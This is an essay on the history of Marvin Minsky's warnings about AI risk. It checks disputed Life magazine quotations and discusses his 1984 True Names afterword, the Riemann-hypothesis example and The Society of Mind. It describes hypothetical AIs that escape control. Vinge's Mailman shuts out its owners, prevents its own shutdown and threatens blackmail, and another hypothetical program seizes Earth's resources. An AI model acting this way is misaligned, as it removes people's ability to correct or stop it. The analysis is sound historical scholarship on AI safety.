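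## How far the Life quotations can be trusted

Minsky disowned quotations in Brad Darrach's article as soon as *Life* printed it in November 1970, and he still called one of them an invention in 1997. The one he clearly rejected was the forecast that a machine would be as intelligent as an average person within three to eight years. Muehlhauser collected the accounts of these denials, and none of the passages he quotes mentions the line about pets.

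### What Minsky denied

The most specific account is in Daniel Crevier's history of the field, *AI* (1993). Crevier quotes the forecast and writes that Minsky "vehemently denied having made it" when he saw it in print, and issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck writes in her own history, *Machines Who Think*, that Minsky was "so exercised" that he wrote a long rebuttal, with a "denial of quotations attributed to him". The plural means that he rejected more than one quotation, but she doesn't say which ones, so the pets line may or may not have been among them.

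Minsky discussed the subject in an interview, "Scientist on the Set", which is the second chapter of *HAL's Legacy* (Stork, 1998). The book, first published in 1997, is about the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Minsky said in the interview that the quotation was "made up", and Muehlhauser takes him to mean the forecast.

The 1970 denial deserves more weight than the 1997 one. In late 1970 the forecast still had three to eight years to run, so Minsky was not disowning a prediction that had already failed. He may have had other motives, such as embarrassment in front of colleagues who thought the dates foolish. By 1997 the last of those dates was 19 years in the past, and anyone would have had a reason to disown the forecast.

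The rebuttal is missing. Muehlhauser ended his study with a list of open questions, including whether anyone still had a copy and what it contained. Without the text, a reader can't tell whether Minsky denied giving Darrach any dates or complained that Darrach had cut off a condition. Crevier's description favours an outright denial, but it isn't in Minsky's own words.

Muehlhauser's and Crevier's silence about the pets remark doesn't show that Minsky accepted it. Muehlhauser was studying forecasts, and Crevier mentioned the denial while discussing a forecast. The pets remark has no date that could turn out wrong, so neither writer had much reason to ask whether Minsky had denied it too.

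### The demonstration that Darrach described

Bertram Raphael, whom Darrach had named as one of the three men in charge of the robot Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, also complained about the article. According to McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, Raphael had spent a lot of time with Darrach and said that the team was "completely taken in" by the reporter's apparent sincerity. He said that Darrach then wrote "as if he'd seen many things he never saw", such as the robot hurrying down the hall from office to office. Raphael said that the team was switching computer systems throughout Darrach's visits and never demonstrated anything for him.

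Darrach opened the article with a first-person account of just such a demonstration. He wrote that he hurried after the robot, stared at the platform with it, and got gooseflesh when he realized they were thinking the same thing. If Raphael was right, Darrach experienced none of this. The institute had photographed Shakey doing the task in October 1969, so Darrach could have built the scene from pictures or from what the scientists told him.

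Raphael's explanation fits the robot's history. He later wrote that the team completed a first version late in 1969 and had replaced practically everything except the vehicle by the end of 1971. *Life* published the article about halfway between those dates. But Raphael is the source for both the history and the complaint, so the history is not independent confirmation. He had also taken his doctorate under Minsky, so he was hardly neutral in a quarrel between Minsky and a reporter. However, his complaint was about his own robot, and he did not need to defend Minsky to make it.

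The complaint matters for the Minsky quotations because a reporter who described a demonstration he had not seen might also have made up quotations. It also weakens the article's two clues to Minsky's tone, the "quiet certitude" and the smile. In the opening scene, Darrach says he looked for a twinkle in a scientist's eye and found none. If he invented that scene, his descriptions of Minsky's manner are weak evidence too.

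Raphael said that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". A quotation taken out of context still contains the speaker's words, though it may leave out a condition or the fact that he was joking, while an imaginary one is no evidence of what he thought. Raphael did not say which quotations were which, at least in the passage Muehlhauser gives, and he could vouch only for conversations he knew about. Nobody in these accounts claims that Darrach never interviewed Minsky.

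### Errors of fact

Darrach's article gets Alan Turing's name wrong and misstates his result. Darrach wrote that "Ronald Turing" had proved 33 years earlier that a computer, "like a brain", could process any kind of information. Turing had shown that one machine could imitate any other. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon explained that somebody must first describe exactly the machine to be imitated, and nobody could do that for the brain. Darrach therefore credited Turing with settling whether a computer could imitate a brain, which researchers were still arguing about.

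Darrach also misspelled the robot Shakey's name as "Shaky", and Muehlhauser knows of no Stanford material that uses that spelling. These errors suggest that nobody in the field read the article before publication, which fits Crevier's report that Minsky learned of the forecast attributed to him only after it was printed.

In *Shakey the Robot*, a short history of the project, the institute, now called SRI, describes Shakey as the first mobile robot able to perceive its surroundings and reason about them. Shakey could do tasks that required planning, finding a route and rearranging simple objects. The article's central feat, with the ramp and the block, falls well within that description, so Shakey really could do it.

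Darrach made other claims that go far beyond Shakey's documented abilities. He wrote that with the right devices and some basic instructions, Shakey could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth, drilling cores and deciding to lay planks across crevices. He also wrote that the team could teach it to recognize a familiar face by adding "a few equations". In his account, the robot rolled down the corridor at about four miles an hour, a brisk walking pace, but Crevier wrote that the real one "could barely negotiate straight corridors". SRI worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972, and the robot gave its last public demonstration in 1973, the earliest year in which Minsky's supposed forecast could have come true.

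In its history, SRI nevertheless cites *Life*'s headline calling Shakey the "first electronic person", along with coverage in *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*, as a sign of how the work caught the public's imagination. It doesn't mention Raphael's complaint.

Darrach gave Minsky's age as 42, though Minsky had turned 43 on 9 August 1970, more than three months before the issue. If they spoke before his birthday, 42 was correct at the time, and Darrach forgot to change it when he added news from that autumn about the project on nursery rhymes. The age has no bearing on whether Darrach quoted Minsky accurately.

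The errors about Shakey are more revealing because they all make the machine seem cleverer than it was. Darrach was similarly optimistic about dates. In his own narration, without attributing the claim to anyone, he wrote that the chess program Mac Hack, which could then beat some gifted amateurs, would "probably master the masters" in four or five years, or by about 1975. Because Darrach was making such forecasts himself, it is hard to tell how much of the printed forecast of a human-level machine by 1978 came from Minsky.

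### The three-to-eight-year forecast

Minsky's published forecast is another reason to doubt the quotation. In his 1967 textbook he had allowed a generation, or until the 1990s. To believe the *Life* forecast, he would have had to move that date about 20 years earlier within three years. The modest proposal that he and Seymour Papert sent to ARPA for 1970–71 also doesn't sound as if they expected to finish by 1973.

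Minsky could still have changed his mind. Muehlhauser quotes a 1988 passage in which Hans Moravec recalls that McCarthy's new group at Stanford set out in 1963 to produce full machine intelligence within ten years, an aim Moravec calls "then-plausible". That decade would have ended in 1973, the first year of the *Life* forecast. The mood at MIT was similar. The computer designer Danny Hillis told McCorduck that the MIT laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he visited as a freshman in 1974, and that general intelligence had not seemed far off. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, he found the problems "looking more difficult".

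Minsky could also be bolder in speech than in a textbook. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said it was still possible that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, "could be as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas" if it had a larger memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone of 2015 does arithmetic 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Someone who thinks existing machines may already be good enough can believe in a very early date, because only the programs are missing and someone might write them soon.

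But Minsky prefaced that remark with "Although I doubt it", and he gave no years. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, complained about the missing dates on the same panel. He called Minsky's predictions "nice bets" and asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" The *Life* quotation, by contrast, gives a narrow range of dates and includes no doubt. If Minsky said something about three to eight years, a reporter could have produced the printed version just by leaving out the doubt.

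In the 1997 interview, Minsky said he had been a realist in the sense of McCarthy's remark that with hard work there would be an intelligent system "in from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser looked for earlier evidence of this view. The earliest endorsement he found from Minsky was in a 1981 article, and the earliest similar remark he found from McCarthy was from 1977, when McCarthy said that the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take five to 500 years. Neither the 1981 article nor the 1977 remark shows what Minsky thought in 1970.

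His recollection also conflicts with his own textbook, in which he was "convinced" that machines would manage nearly everything within a generation. That leaves no room for a wait of four centuries. Minsky seems to have remembered his later caution as if he had always had it. This makes him a poor witness to his beliefs in 1970, but he could still be right that he never said "three to eight years".

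The 1997 answer and the *Life* forecast both contain the awkward phrase "in from", as in "in from three to eight years". Minsky may have talked like that, in which case Darrach may have heard a similar sentence with different numbers. Or Minsky may have been parodying the printed sentence in the interview, and the phrase alone isn't enough to tell which.

Minsky probably did not make the forecast as Life printed it. He denied it at once, it contradicts what he had published, and it comes from a reporter who exaggerated other things in the same direction. Anyone who quotes it should also report his denial.

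### Control and pets

The remarks about losing control are easier to trust because they fit the end of the 1966 essay, where Minsky already doubted that people could control machines superior to them. The spiral he feared in *Life* is also close to the essay's "rapid evolutionary process".

This agreement shows that Minsky could have made the remarks, but it doesn't prove that he did. Arthur C. Clarke had quoted the 1966 passage in *Playboy* two years before the *Life* article, so Darrach could have read the idea there and written a matching sentence. The known parts of the 1966 ending also contain nothing like the arguments about the Russians and about cutting off a country's food supply.

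Even so, relying on the remarks about control would do less harm than relying on the three-to-eight-year forecast, which gives a date that is wrong by about two decades. If Darrach invented the remarks, they would still express a doubt that Minsky had put in print four years earlier. A historian can therefore use the passage on control as evidence of what worried Minsky, so long as the argument doesn't depend on the exact words.

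The pets line falls somewhere in between. It follows naturally from the sentences about control, but neither the 1966 essay nor the 1967 forecast contains anything like the image of people as pets. In *This Could Be Important*, a memoir of her years among AI researchers, McCorduck (2019) credits the idea to Ed Fredkin, a computer scientist then at MIT. She recalls that more than forty years earlier he had expected mature machines to find humans dull and perhaps keep them as pets.

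McCorduck had written about the *Life* article in her earlier history, so she had probably seen the line attributed to Minsky, but she still credited Fredkin. She gives no source for the memory, though, and "more than forty years ago" only places it before about 1979. Fredkin may have been repeating what he had read in *Life*. Or the joke may have been circulating at MIT in 1970, and Darrach could have heard it from Minsky, or heard it from someone else and attributed it to Minsky, the most famous person there.

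The two versions also make different points. In Fredkin's, the machines would keep people as pets because people are boring company. In *Life*, people have already lost control and will be lucky if the machines keep them as pets. McCorduck compares Fredkin's idea with the 2013 film *Her*, in which bored machines leave, a comparison that would make little sense for the *Life* version.

Darrach's report is the only surviving evidence that Minsky said the line, though nothing in that evidence gives particular reason to think the quotation is false. It is fair to attribute it to Minsky "as quoted in *Life*", but the evidence does not establish that he said it.

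### Later versions

Most people who know these quotations have not read the article, and later writers have changed them in several ways. In a 1997 story for the week of HAL's fictional birthday, the Los Angeles Times presented the forecast as something that Minsky "told Life magazine in 1970". It used the forecast to show that researchers of the period had "enthusiastically agreed" that a machine like HAL could exist by 1997. Minsky's genuine forecast of 1967 would have supported this point far better, because its deadline fell at almost exactly that time, whereas the *Life* quotation predicted such a machine some 20 years earlier. *HAL's Legacy*, published the same year as the newspaper story, includes Minsky's statement that the quotation was "made up".

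Writers have also moved the two quotations closer together. In *Life*, the forecast comes on the second page of the text and the pets line on the last. *This week in The History of AI*, a short web article, joins them with the phrase "further added", so a reader would naturally conclude that Minsky expected people to become pets within eight years. The article calls the robot "Shakey the Dog" and doesn't mention a denial, but it correctly describes the pets line as a warning against letting computers control vital systems.

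The garbled line in *American Heritage* (2001), in which computers "won't even keep us as pets" within ten years, changes the meaning by ruling out what was the lucky outcome in *Life*. It also drops the word "might" and the condition that computers had taken control, and adds a deadline that was not in *Life*. The ten years could have come from another founder's forecast, though this is a guess. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and *American Heritage* quotes a different Simon forecast in the next sentence. The article is now on the *American Heritage* website under the date March 2025, so readers may mistake a 24-year-old error for recent research.

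Even Muehlhauser, who checked the original issue, copied a few words wrongly. In his version the machine "will be able to educate itself with fantastic speed", but *Life* printed "will begin to educate itself", which describes something the machine does, not just something it could do. He also gives the title as "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", which combines the printed title with the scientist's greeting in the opening scene.

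## The 1984 afterword to True Names and the danger of machines that grant wishes

In 1984 Minsky again wrote about the dangers of powerful machines, this time under his own name, in the afterword to an edition of *True Names*. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University, had first published the science-fiction novella in 1981. The historian Janet Abbate, in *True Risks?*, credits it with inspiring a generation of computer scientists to think about life online in new ways. Its heroes are hackers who call themselves warlocks. They plug into a worldwide computer network that looks to them like a world of magic, where they fight a mysterious opponent called the Mailman.

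Minsky's afterword survives in three versions, with much the same warnings in each. Readers in 1984 saw the one in Vinge's *True Names*. An MIT file, Minsky's *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, is dated 1 October 1984. A web version, Minsky's *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, has the same date but is labelled "considerably revised" in a note at the top. Muehlhauser, in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, dates the original to 1983, but the version in the book mentions the Macintosh, which Apple launched in January 1984, so Minsky probably finished or revised it that year. He also reused much of the material in an after-dinner speech at a computer industry conference in 1985, according to the blogger ^z, in *MarvinMinskySpeaks*.

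### Saying what, not how

Most of the afterword is about how people use symbols to deal with things they don't understand, and the warnings take up only three paragraphs. Minsky reached them by predicting that people would stop programming computers step by step and would instead express what they wanted done through gestures, examples or something like ordinary language. "Immense, intelligent, intention-understanding programs" would then write the code. He thought people would welcome this because "no user really cares about how a program works".

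One risk of this arrangement is self-deception. People like to believe that they know what they want and just can't put it into words. Minsky called this a "pre-Freudian" picture, because it assumes that the mind contains a self with "pure and unmixed wishes". He thought people weren't made that way, and in the web version he added, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." Someone who asks for a safe city may want protection from criminals and also want the police to leave him alone, and a better language for giving orders wouldn't resolve that conflict.

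Minsky doubted that people have a finished set of true desires that they only need to put into words. The Alignment Forum's *History of AI Risk Thought* describes his worry as the difficulty of "expressing our true desires", which is close to the belief he was attacking.

The other risk comes from not understanding how a wish will come true. Minsky thought it "always dangerous to leave much choice of means to any servants", whether people program them or not. The more methods a servant may use, the more ways there are for an accident to happen, and the master may find out too late to turn back. Restricting the servant to approved methods removes the danger but also much of the benefit, because a clever servant is useful for its freedom to choose a method that the master might never have thought of.

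Minsky compared this risk to Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. In Jacobs's story, a couple wish for £200 without specifying where the money should come from, and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. The apprentice's enchanted broom floods the house because he doesn't know the spell that stops it. Only Faust deals with a devil who means him harm, and the broom does its damage without malice.

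### The genie's first wish

Minsky reserved the phrase "ultimate risk" for programs designed to achieve goals and to make themselves more powerful "by using learning and self-evolution methods". In 1966 he had described such a program without saying whether the outcome would be good or bad. In the afterword he called it a danger and argued that people would build it anyway, because they would want the power and would want to avoid the effort of working out what they desired.

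He illustrated the second motive with a genie who offers three wishes, and asked whether the first would not be "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!" Minsky's wisher asks the genie to choose the wish, whereas in the usual story the wisher knows what to ask for and regrets the result. If Minsky was right that people have no single, settled set of desires, the genie would have to decide on an answer rather than look it up, and the wisher would have no clear desire to check it against.

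The *History of AI Risk Thought* also links Minsky's ideas to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a later proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on that. This is a careful version of the genie's first wish, though Minsky had presented that wish as a temptation.

With machines this powerful, he wrote, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to place their goals ahead of people's. He gave four fictional examples. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* are directed to serve people and guard them from harm. According to Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, they do this by interfering in every aspect of life, and they lobotomize people who resist. The computer in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* protects people from an enemy they don't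 suspect, and HAL, from the film Minsky had advised on, considers the crew unfit for its mission. These three machines all start from a purpose that people gave them, but Minsky wrote that the fourth, Vinge's Mailman, has "motives of its very own".

In the book and the MIT file, Minsky blames "we greedy, lazy, master-minds" for building such programs. Muehlhauser's quotation has "our greedy, lazy, masterminds", and the web version also has "our". With "we", Minsky included himself and his readers among the people who would make the mistake, while "our" seems to blame a few clever people in charge.

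### How the Mailman took over

Vinge's explanation of the Mailman fits Minsky's warning better than Minsky's description of him does. At the end of the novella, a warlock called Erythrina reveals that the Mailman was a program. A team at the US National Security Agency, trying to automate the protection of the computer network, had written a small core program that would live inside large systems and slowly grow in power, regardless of the human operators' "policies or mistakes". The managers cancelled the project, but someone carelessly left a copy running.

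The program's goal was therefore to protect the network. Vinge describes only the start and end of what followed, but the steps in between are easy to infer. Outsiders can break in, so the program shuts them out. Operators can damage the network by mistake, so the program takes decisions away from them. The owners could switch the program off, which would leave the network unprotected, so it has to stop them too. People outside the network could still destroy its machines, so the program needs a way to threaten them. Erythrina suspects that the Mailman would eventually have used nuclear blackmail.

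Each step follows from the goal and a fact about the world, without any wish to hurt people. The goal doesn't include avoiding harm to the owners. The designers presumably wanted the network to be safe for them, but didn't build that condition into the program. Erythrina says that the Mailman was "only doing what he had been designed to do".

Even with an added instruction to obey its owners, the program could still overrule people. The designers also wanted protection from the operators' mistakes, so the program would have to decide which orders were mistakes.

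Such a clever program would probably know what its makers meant, but the knowledge would change nothing unless its goal was to do what they meant. The intention-understanding programs that Minsky expected would have that goal, so they would be safer than the Mailman. They would still run into the problem of self-deception, because the makers wanted operators to be unable to spoil the program and yet able to control it.

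In Vinge's story, the Mailman is a program that carries out its assignment too well. Minsky's phrase about the Mailman's own motives suggests a rebellion instead, and he didn't correct it in the later versions.

Erythrina, an old woman in failing health, then adapts the Mailman's core program to hold her personality so that she can go on living in the network after her body dies. Minsky was more curious than alarmed about this. He asked whether such beings would be "genuine extensions of those real people" or artificial things that merely resemble them. He thought a simulated life could be much like an ordinary one, because people are already processes running in the machinery of the brain. He wrote that computer memory that cost a million dollars in 1960 now cost a hundred, and that the only thing missing was most of the knowledge needed to make machines intelligent. He gave no date for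 when that would come, writing instead, "Never say 'Never'."

### The program that proves the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known example of this danger attributed to Minsky is a program set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The program takes over all the Earth's resources to build computers that will help it find a proof. This example does not appear in any of the three versions of the afterword.

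Although a proof fits on paper, a program could use a whole planet to search for one, because there is no way to know in advance how long the search will take, and every extra computer improves the chances of success. If no proof exists, the search may never end. The instruction sets no limit on what the program may use, and farms and cities take up land and energy that could run computers. The program would be following its instructions correctly, but its makers asked only for a proof and left out everything else they cared about.

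The usual source is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They write that Minsky "once suggested" the scenario, but don't say where or when. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the passage in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013). Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* repeats the claim in nearly the same words.

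The quoted wording must be later than the textbook's 2003 edition, to which people commonly trace the passage, because it begins with "Similarly" and follows a reference to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The 2003 chapter, *Philosophical Foundations*, already has a section on the risks of AI, including the end of the human race. Russell and Norvig later revised that section, replacing the loss of privacy in the list of risks with the use of AI for "undesirable ends". The Riemann sentence may have been in the 2003 edition in another form, but the later wording doesn't prove it.

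The example is older than that wording. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* points to a fuller discussion in Yudkowsky's 2001 *Creating Friendly AI* and says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, in slightly different phrasing.

The closest thing to a source is a recollection that the engineer Eric Drexler published in 2015, which Muehlhauser's post quotes along with the afterword. Drexler recalled a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky said that turning the resources of the universe into computers is a potential subgoal of a machine trying to play perfect chess. Drexler worked on building materials and machines atom by atom, and he said in a talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), that Minsky had chaired his doctoral committee.

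Chess helps explain why a machine would need more and more computers. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a machine that tried to work through all of them would never have enough computers. Drexler also remembered a comparison with a baby, for whom learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. A small goal can therefore lead to an enormous task. If that task is useful for many other goals, programs with quite different goals might all take it on. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* gives the example of a factory program that turns the Earth into paperclips.

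Muehlhauser credits Minsky with having argued by 1990 that gaining resources is a natural subgoal of almost any final goal. That claim is broader than Drexler's recollection, in which Minsky mentioned one machine and one goal. Drexler was also writing 25 years after the conversation. Omohundro had used a chess program to make a similar point seven years before Drexler wrote, and this could have coloured Drexler's memory. Still, Minsky probably did use such an example in conversation, since the detail about the baby is specific and Drexler knew him well. Russell and Norvig may have heard a version with the Riemann hypothesis, or the chess example may have changed into the Riemann one as people retold it. Until a text turns up, the Riemann example is reported speech, and even less is known about its origin than about that of the pets line.

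### Obedience instead of rebellion

In *Life*, a computer might cancel its ethical instructions and put efficiency first. The machines in the wish stories do what they were told, and the harm comes from the instructions themselves. The two dangers call for different precautions. Engineers who feared the computer in *Life* would try to make its instructions impossible to change. If the instructions were badly chosen, this would make things worse, because people couldn't correct them either.

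Minsky's "ultimate risk" falls on both sides of this line. A machine that places its goals ahead of people's could be a rebel, as he took the Mailman to be, or a servant that follows its orders despite everyone's protests, like Williamson's robots. He didn't separate the two cases, and their effects on the people living with them might be similar.

The afterword also partly supports the *Life* article. Minsky's remarks on self-deception are close to Darrach's paraphrase that people cannot guarantee their decisions serve their own interests, so the paraphrase was probably fair. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* names Minsky with Turing, Wiener and Good among those who pointed to the long-term risks of AI. The afterword is better evidence that he did so than the pets line, because he wrote it himself.

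## The Society of Mind (1986) and the view that people are machines

In the 1984 afterword, Minsky denied that people have an inner self with unmixed wishes. He was relying on a theory that he and Seymour Papert had been developing since about 1970, which he published in full in *The Society of Mind* (Minsky, 1986). He set out to explain how a mind can arise from mindless parts, which he called agents. Each agent does "some simple thing that needs no mind or thought at all", and a person's intelligence comes from the way a great many of them work together.

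Minsky did not allow any agent to be intelligent, because explaining thought with a small thinker inside the head leaves that thinker unexplained. He compared this mistake to a nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that Edgar Allan Poe exposed as a box with a man inside. Whenever an agent turned out to need a complicated ability, he broke it up into a group of simpler agents.

### A tower of blocks

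The book's first long example is a child stacking blocks. In the child's mind, an agent called Builder, which can't stack anything itself, switches on three others: Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End decides whether the tower is high enough. Adding a block is also too big a job for one agent, so Add switches on Find, Get and Put. Find relies on See, which has to pick out a block whatever its colour or size, even when something partly hides it. Get uses Move and Grasp to bring the hand to the block and take hold of it, and Put uses Move and Release to set it on top. The process repeats until End stops it.

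Someone watching the tower go up would think that Builder knows how to build, but inside there are only switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky called Builder on its own an agent, which knows nothing, and Builder together with everything it switches on an agency, which knows its job. The skill lies in the connections, so a list of the parts alone would not show what they do.

Minsky made the same point with a mouse in a box. A single board can't hold a mouse, but six boards nailed together can, because each one blocks a direction of escape. The box needs no special ingredient to hold the mouse.

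In the late 1960s Minsky, Papert and their students built a robot that could stack blocks. The work took several years and used a mechanical hand, a television camera and hundreds of small programs. When the camera programs proved unreliable, the team added others that checked their results with touch sensors in the fingers. They also had to confirm that each planned step had really happened. The Find program could choose a block that was already holding up the tower. People call the ability to avoid this mistake common sense, but Minsky wrote that no one knew exactly how they do it.

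### Having another way

Minsky thought that minds are reliable because they have several ways of doing the same thing. When one method fails, a person can try another, look at the problem differently, or fall back on a skill from an earlier stage of life.

Minsky (1982) had already explained understanding in this way in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, an essay for researchers in *AI Magazine*. He asked what a number means to someone. A person can count up to five, match five things one by one against a standard set, see them as a two and a three, or recognize a familiar shape such as a pentagon. Minsky argued that none of these is the real meaning of five, and that understanding five consists of having the whole web of methods, each of which helps when another fails. A machine with only a single strict definition would understand nothing, and neither would a person with only that definition.

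A common complaint about intelligent programs is that they only use tricks. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, the algebra program Minsky had described in 1966, relied on the guess that "is" usually means "equals" and had no information that "age" refers to time. Minsky conceded this, but wondered whether meanings themselves are "clever bags of tricks". If they are, a person differs from STUDENT in having far more tricks and better connections between them, a very large difference that more engineering could in principle remove.

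### Who is in charge

The child who likes building towers also likes knocking them down, so Minsky added an agent called Wrecker. When there is nothing to smash, Wrecker can set Builder to work. The two may then conflict, with Wrecker ready to smash the tower while Builder is still making it taller. An agent above them, Play-with-Blocks, might settle the conflict, but it competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals, and Play itself competes with Eat and Sleep.

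No agent in this scheme decides for the child as a whole. Whether the child wants the tower up or down depends on which agents are dominant at that moment. This gives a mechanism for the unclear wishes Minsky had written about in the afterword, since a genie that looked inside the child for one true wish would find two competing agents, Builder and Wrecker.

Closer to Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind*, a short web account of the theory, includes Minsky's remark that the brain has "no place that knows everything". He explained people's feeling that they nevertheless have a single self by saying that they build models of themselves, much as they build models of their friends, to answer questions. He imagined asking a woman called Mary to describe herself. Some of her answers would be about her body, such as her height and weight, and others would be about her ambitions, fears and wishes, with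 very little in between. If asked what kind of thing she is, she could consult only her model of herself, so she would say that she is a body with a separate mind.

On this account, a machine with the same kind of model would insist that it was more than a machine. Minsky had predicted this in an earlier paper, "Matter, Mind, and Models", where he wrote that intelligent machines would probably be "as confused and as stubborn as men" about consciousness and free will. The argument explains why people would believe in a separate mind even if they had none. It does not prove that they have none, because a true belief could also come from a model.

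### Minds in other materials

Minsky summed up his position as "Minds are simply what brains do." In his account, a mind is the process that carries a brain from one state to the next. Predicting what Builder will do requires knowing how each agent responds to the others and which ones it connects to, but not what the agents are made of. Builder is made of nerve cells in the child and was made of computer programs in the robot. In principle, then, a mind does not need living tissue. Minsky had reportedly called the brain a computer made of meat in *Life*, and the book gives a reason to treat the meat as incidental.

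Minsky's argument depends on the claim that only states and connections matter. He saw "not the slightest reason to doubt" that brains are machines whose parts obey physical law. A critic can agree with that and still ask whether a copy in another material would feel anything, since feeling might depend on something in the cells that a description of their states leaves out. Minsky thought the copy would have the same feelings because it would go through the same processes, but this assumes that the processes are enough to produce the feelings, which is the point in dispute.

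He also asked what makes someone the same person. Suppose a man borrows a boat and secretly replaces every board before he returns it. Minsky thought that whether it is still the owner's boat is a question about the word "same", which is a matter of degree. He applied this to a person whose brain cells are replaced by computer chips, an early version of the brain replacement he discussed in 1994. One objection is that the chips would never match the cells exactly. Minsky replied that people also change from moment to moment, so anyone who thinks such tiny differences matter must conclude that nobody stays the same person.

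That reply addresses tiny differences but sets no limit on how far they can add up. If sameness comes in degrees, then the difference between people who become machines and people who leave machines as their heirs is also a matter of degree.

In the book, Minsky also accepted that people ought to feel offended at being compared to a trivial machine. But he thought the word "machine" was out of date, because it still made people think of pulleys, locomotives and typewriters. The computers of the 1940s had thousands of parts and those of the 1980s had millions, while a brain has billions of cells, each connected to thousands of others. He still called people machines, but in a broader sense that he did not consider demeaning, and he ended the passage by promising readers more self-respect "in knowing what wonderful machines we are".

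Minsky also liked the comparison for a practical reason. In an interview for a 1981 profile, he said that a child who gets a strange result should ask what procedure in his head produced it, as a programmer would look for a bug. The aim was to "depersonalize your interior". A person can find and correct a fault in a procedure, but has little to work with if he thinks of himself as a bad person.

### Responsibility without a self

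Courts treat a person as one agent who could have acted differently. In Minsky's account, a person consists only of processes that set one another going, and none of them is in charge. If that is right, it is hard to see whom anyone could praise or blame, and punishing someone for an assault seems to make little sense.

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky wrote that everything that happens follows from fixed laws or from chance, and that neither leaves people any choice. People therefore imagine a third possibility, he argued, and call it freedom of the will. In his view, it covers only what nobody can yet explain, so it shrinks whenever someone finds a cause.

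Minsky replied that people should go on believing in voluntary action anyway. Without that idea, he argued, children could not learn from fault or virtue, and adults might become depressed about a future they could not affect. He wrote that people are "virtually forced to maintain that belief, even though we know it's false". He had made a similar argument about the single self in the 1982 essay, calling it a myth that underlies law and morality and advising against changing it for social purposes because that would be "too risky".

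This shows that the belief is useful, but not that anyone deserves blame. A judge who accepted this argument would be sentencing people based on a belief he thought false. The book suggests a better reply, which Minsky did not use when he discussed free will. He had argued that Builder, as an agency, knows how to build, although no switch inside it knows anything. Likewise, a whole person might make a choice and answer for it, although no agent inside the person chooses. The same would be true of a machine with enough agents, so holding machines responsible would be no stranger than holding people responsible.

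### The 1981 New Yorker profile

Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who had known Minsky since the late 1940s, published the profile in *The New Yorker*. He began with a July 1979 contest in Monte Carlo in which a backgammon program by Hans Berliner beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, seven games to one. Bernstein expected checkers, chess and go to follow, probably quite soon, and wondered what this would do to people's sense of their own "uniqueness and worth".

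Minsky was less interested in such victories. He told Bernstein that the expertise a computer needs for calculus is "fundamentally easy", and that he was more impressed when a program did something childish, because children have to combine many kinds of knowledge. By that standard, a machine could beat every champion and still be much worse than a six-year-old at combining different kinds of knowledge.

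Bernstein paraphrased Minsky's view of the longer run. Minsky saw artificial intelligence as a kind of evolution and thought that machines might develop intelligence as animals had, but in less time "as we guide the evolution of machines". Bernstein's account gives no date, and people remain in control.

Minsky's last quoted words from 1981 come closest to a forecast that machines would outgrow people. He was trying to design many simple learning machines, each of which would learn what the others were good at. Eventually he hoped "to close the circle", so that the system could work out its own improvements. He added, "That, at least, is my fantasy." The society of mind was therefore also his plan for building the self-improving program he had described in 1966. He presented it as a hope, without the certainty that Darrach had attributed to him.

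A writer who admired Minsky reported these words and may have presented him favorably, but Minsky said much the same in print a year later.

### The 1982 essay on the future

Minsky spent most of the *AI Magazine* essay arguing against reasons for thinking that computers must always fall short of people. One such reason is that computers do only what their programmers tell them. His counterexample was the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. A programmer gave it rules of the form "if the difference between what you have and what you want is of this kind, try this method", without knowing which rules it would need. It searched the way a person climbs a hill in the dark, by always going up the slope, and could get stuck on a minor peak in the same way.

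In the magazine's text, Minsky then wrote that "a generation later" researchers should be experimenting with programs that "write better programs to replace themselves". Here programs replace other programs, and people still run the experiments.

He went further in another version of the essay, which lists the magazine as its first place of publication. Minsky argued there that people are only slightly self-aware, because most of what they believe about their own minds is guesswork. A program could keep records of its own workings and study them, so machines might in principle have "even more and better consciousness than people have". Engineers can also wire a machine as they like, without the constraints that evolution placed on human brains. He saw no reason why machines that kept changing themselves for long enough should not "reach for richer mental lives than people have".

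Minsky also had doubts about giving machines the insight they would need to improve themselves. "This might not be so wise to do," he wrote, two years before he called such programs the ultimate risk. But he thought that sending a robot on a long and important task without any insight into its own abilities might also be too risky, because it could start projects that it couldn't finish. This reason for giving machines such insight differs from the greed and laziness he blamed in 1984. Even careful engineers could give a robot the means to rewrite itself, because they would give it self-knowledge for the sake of safety.

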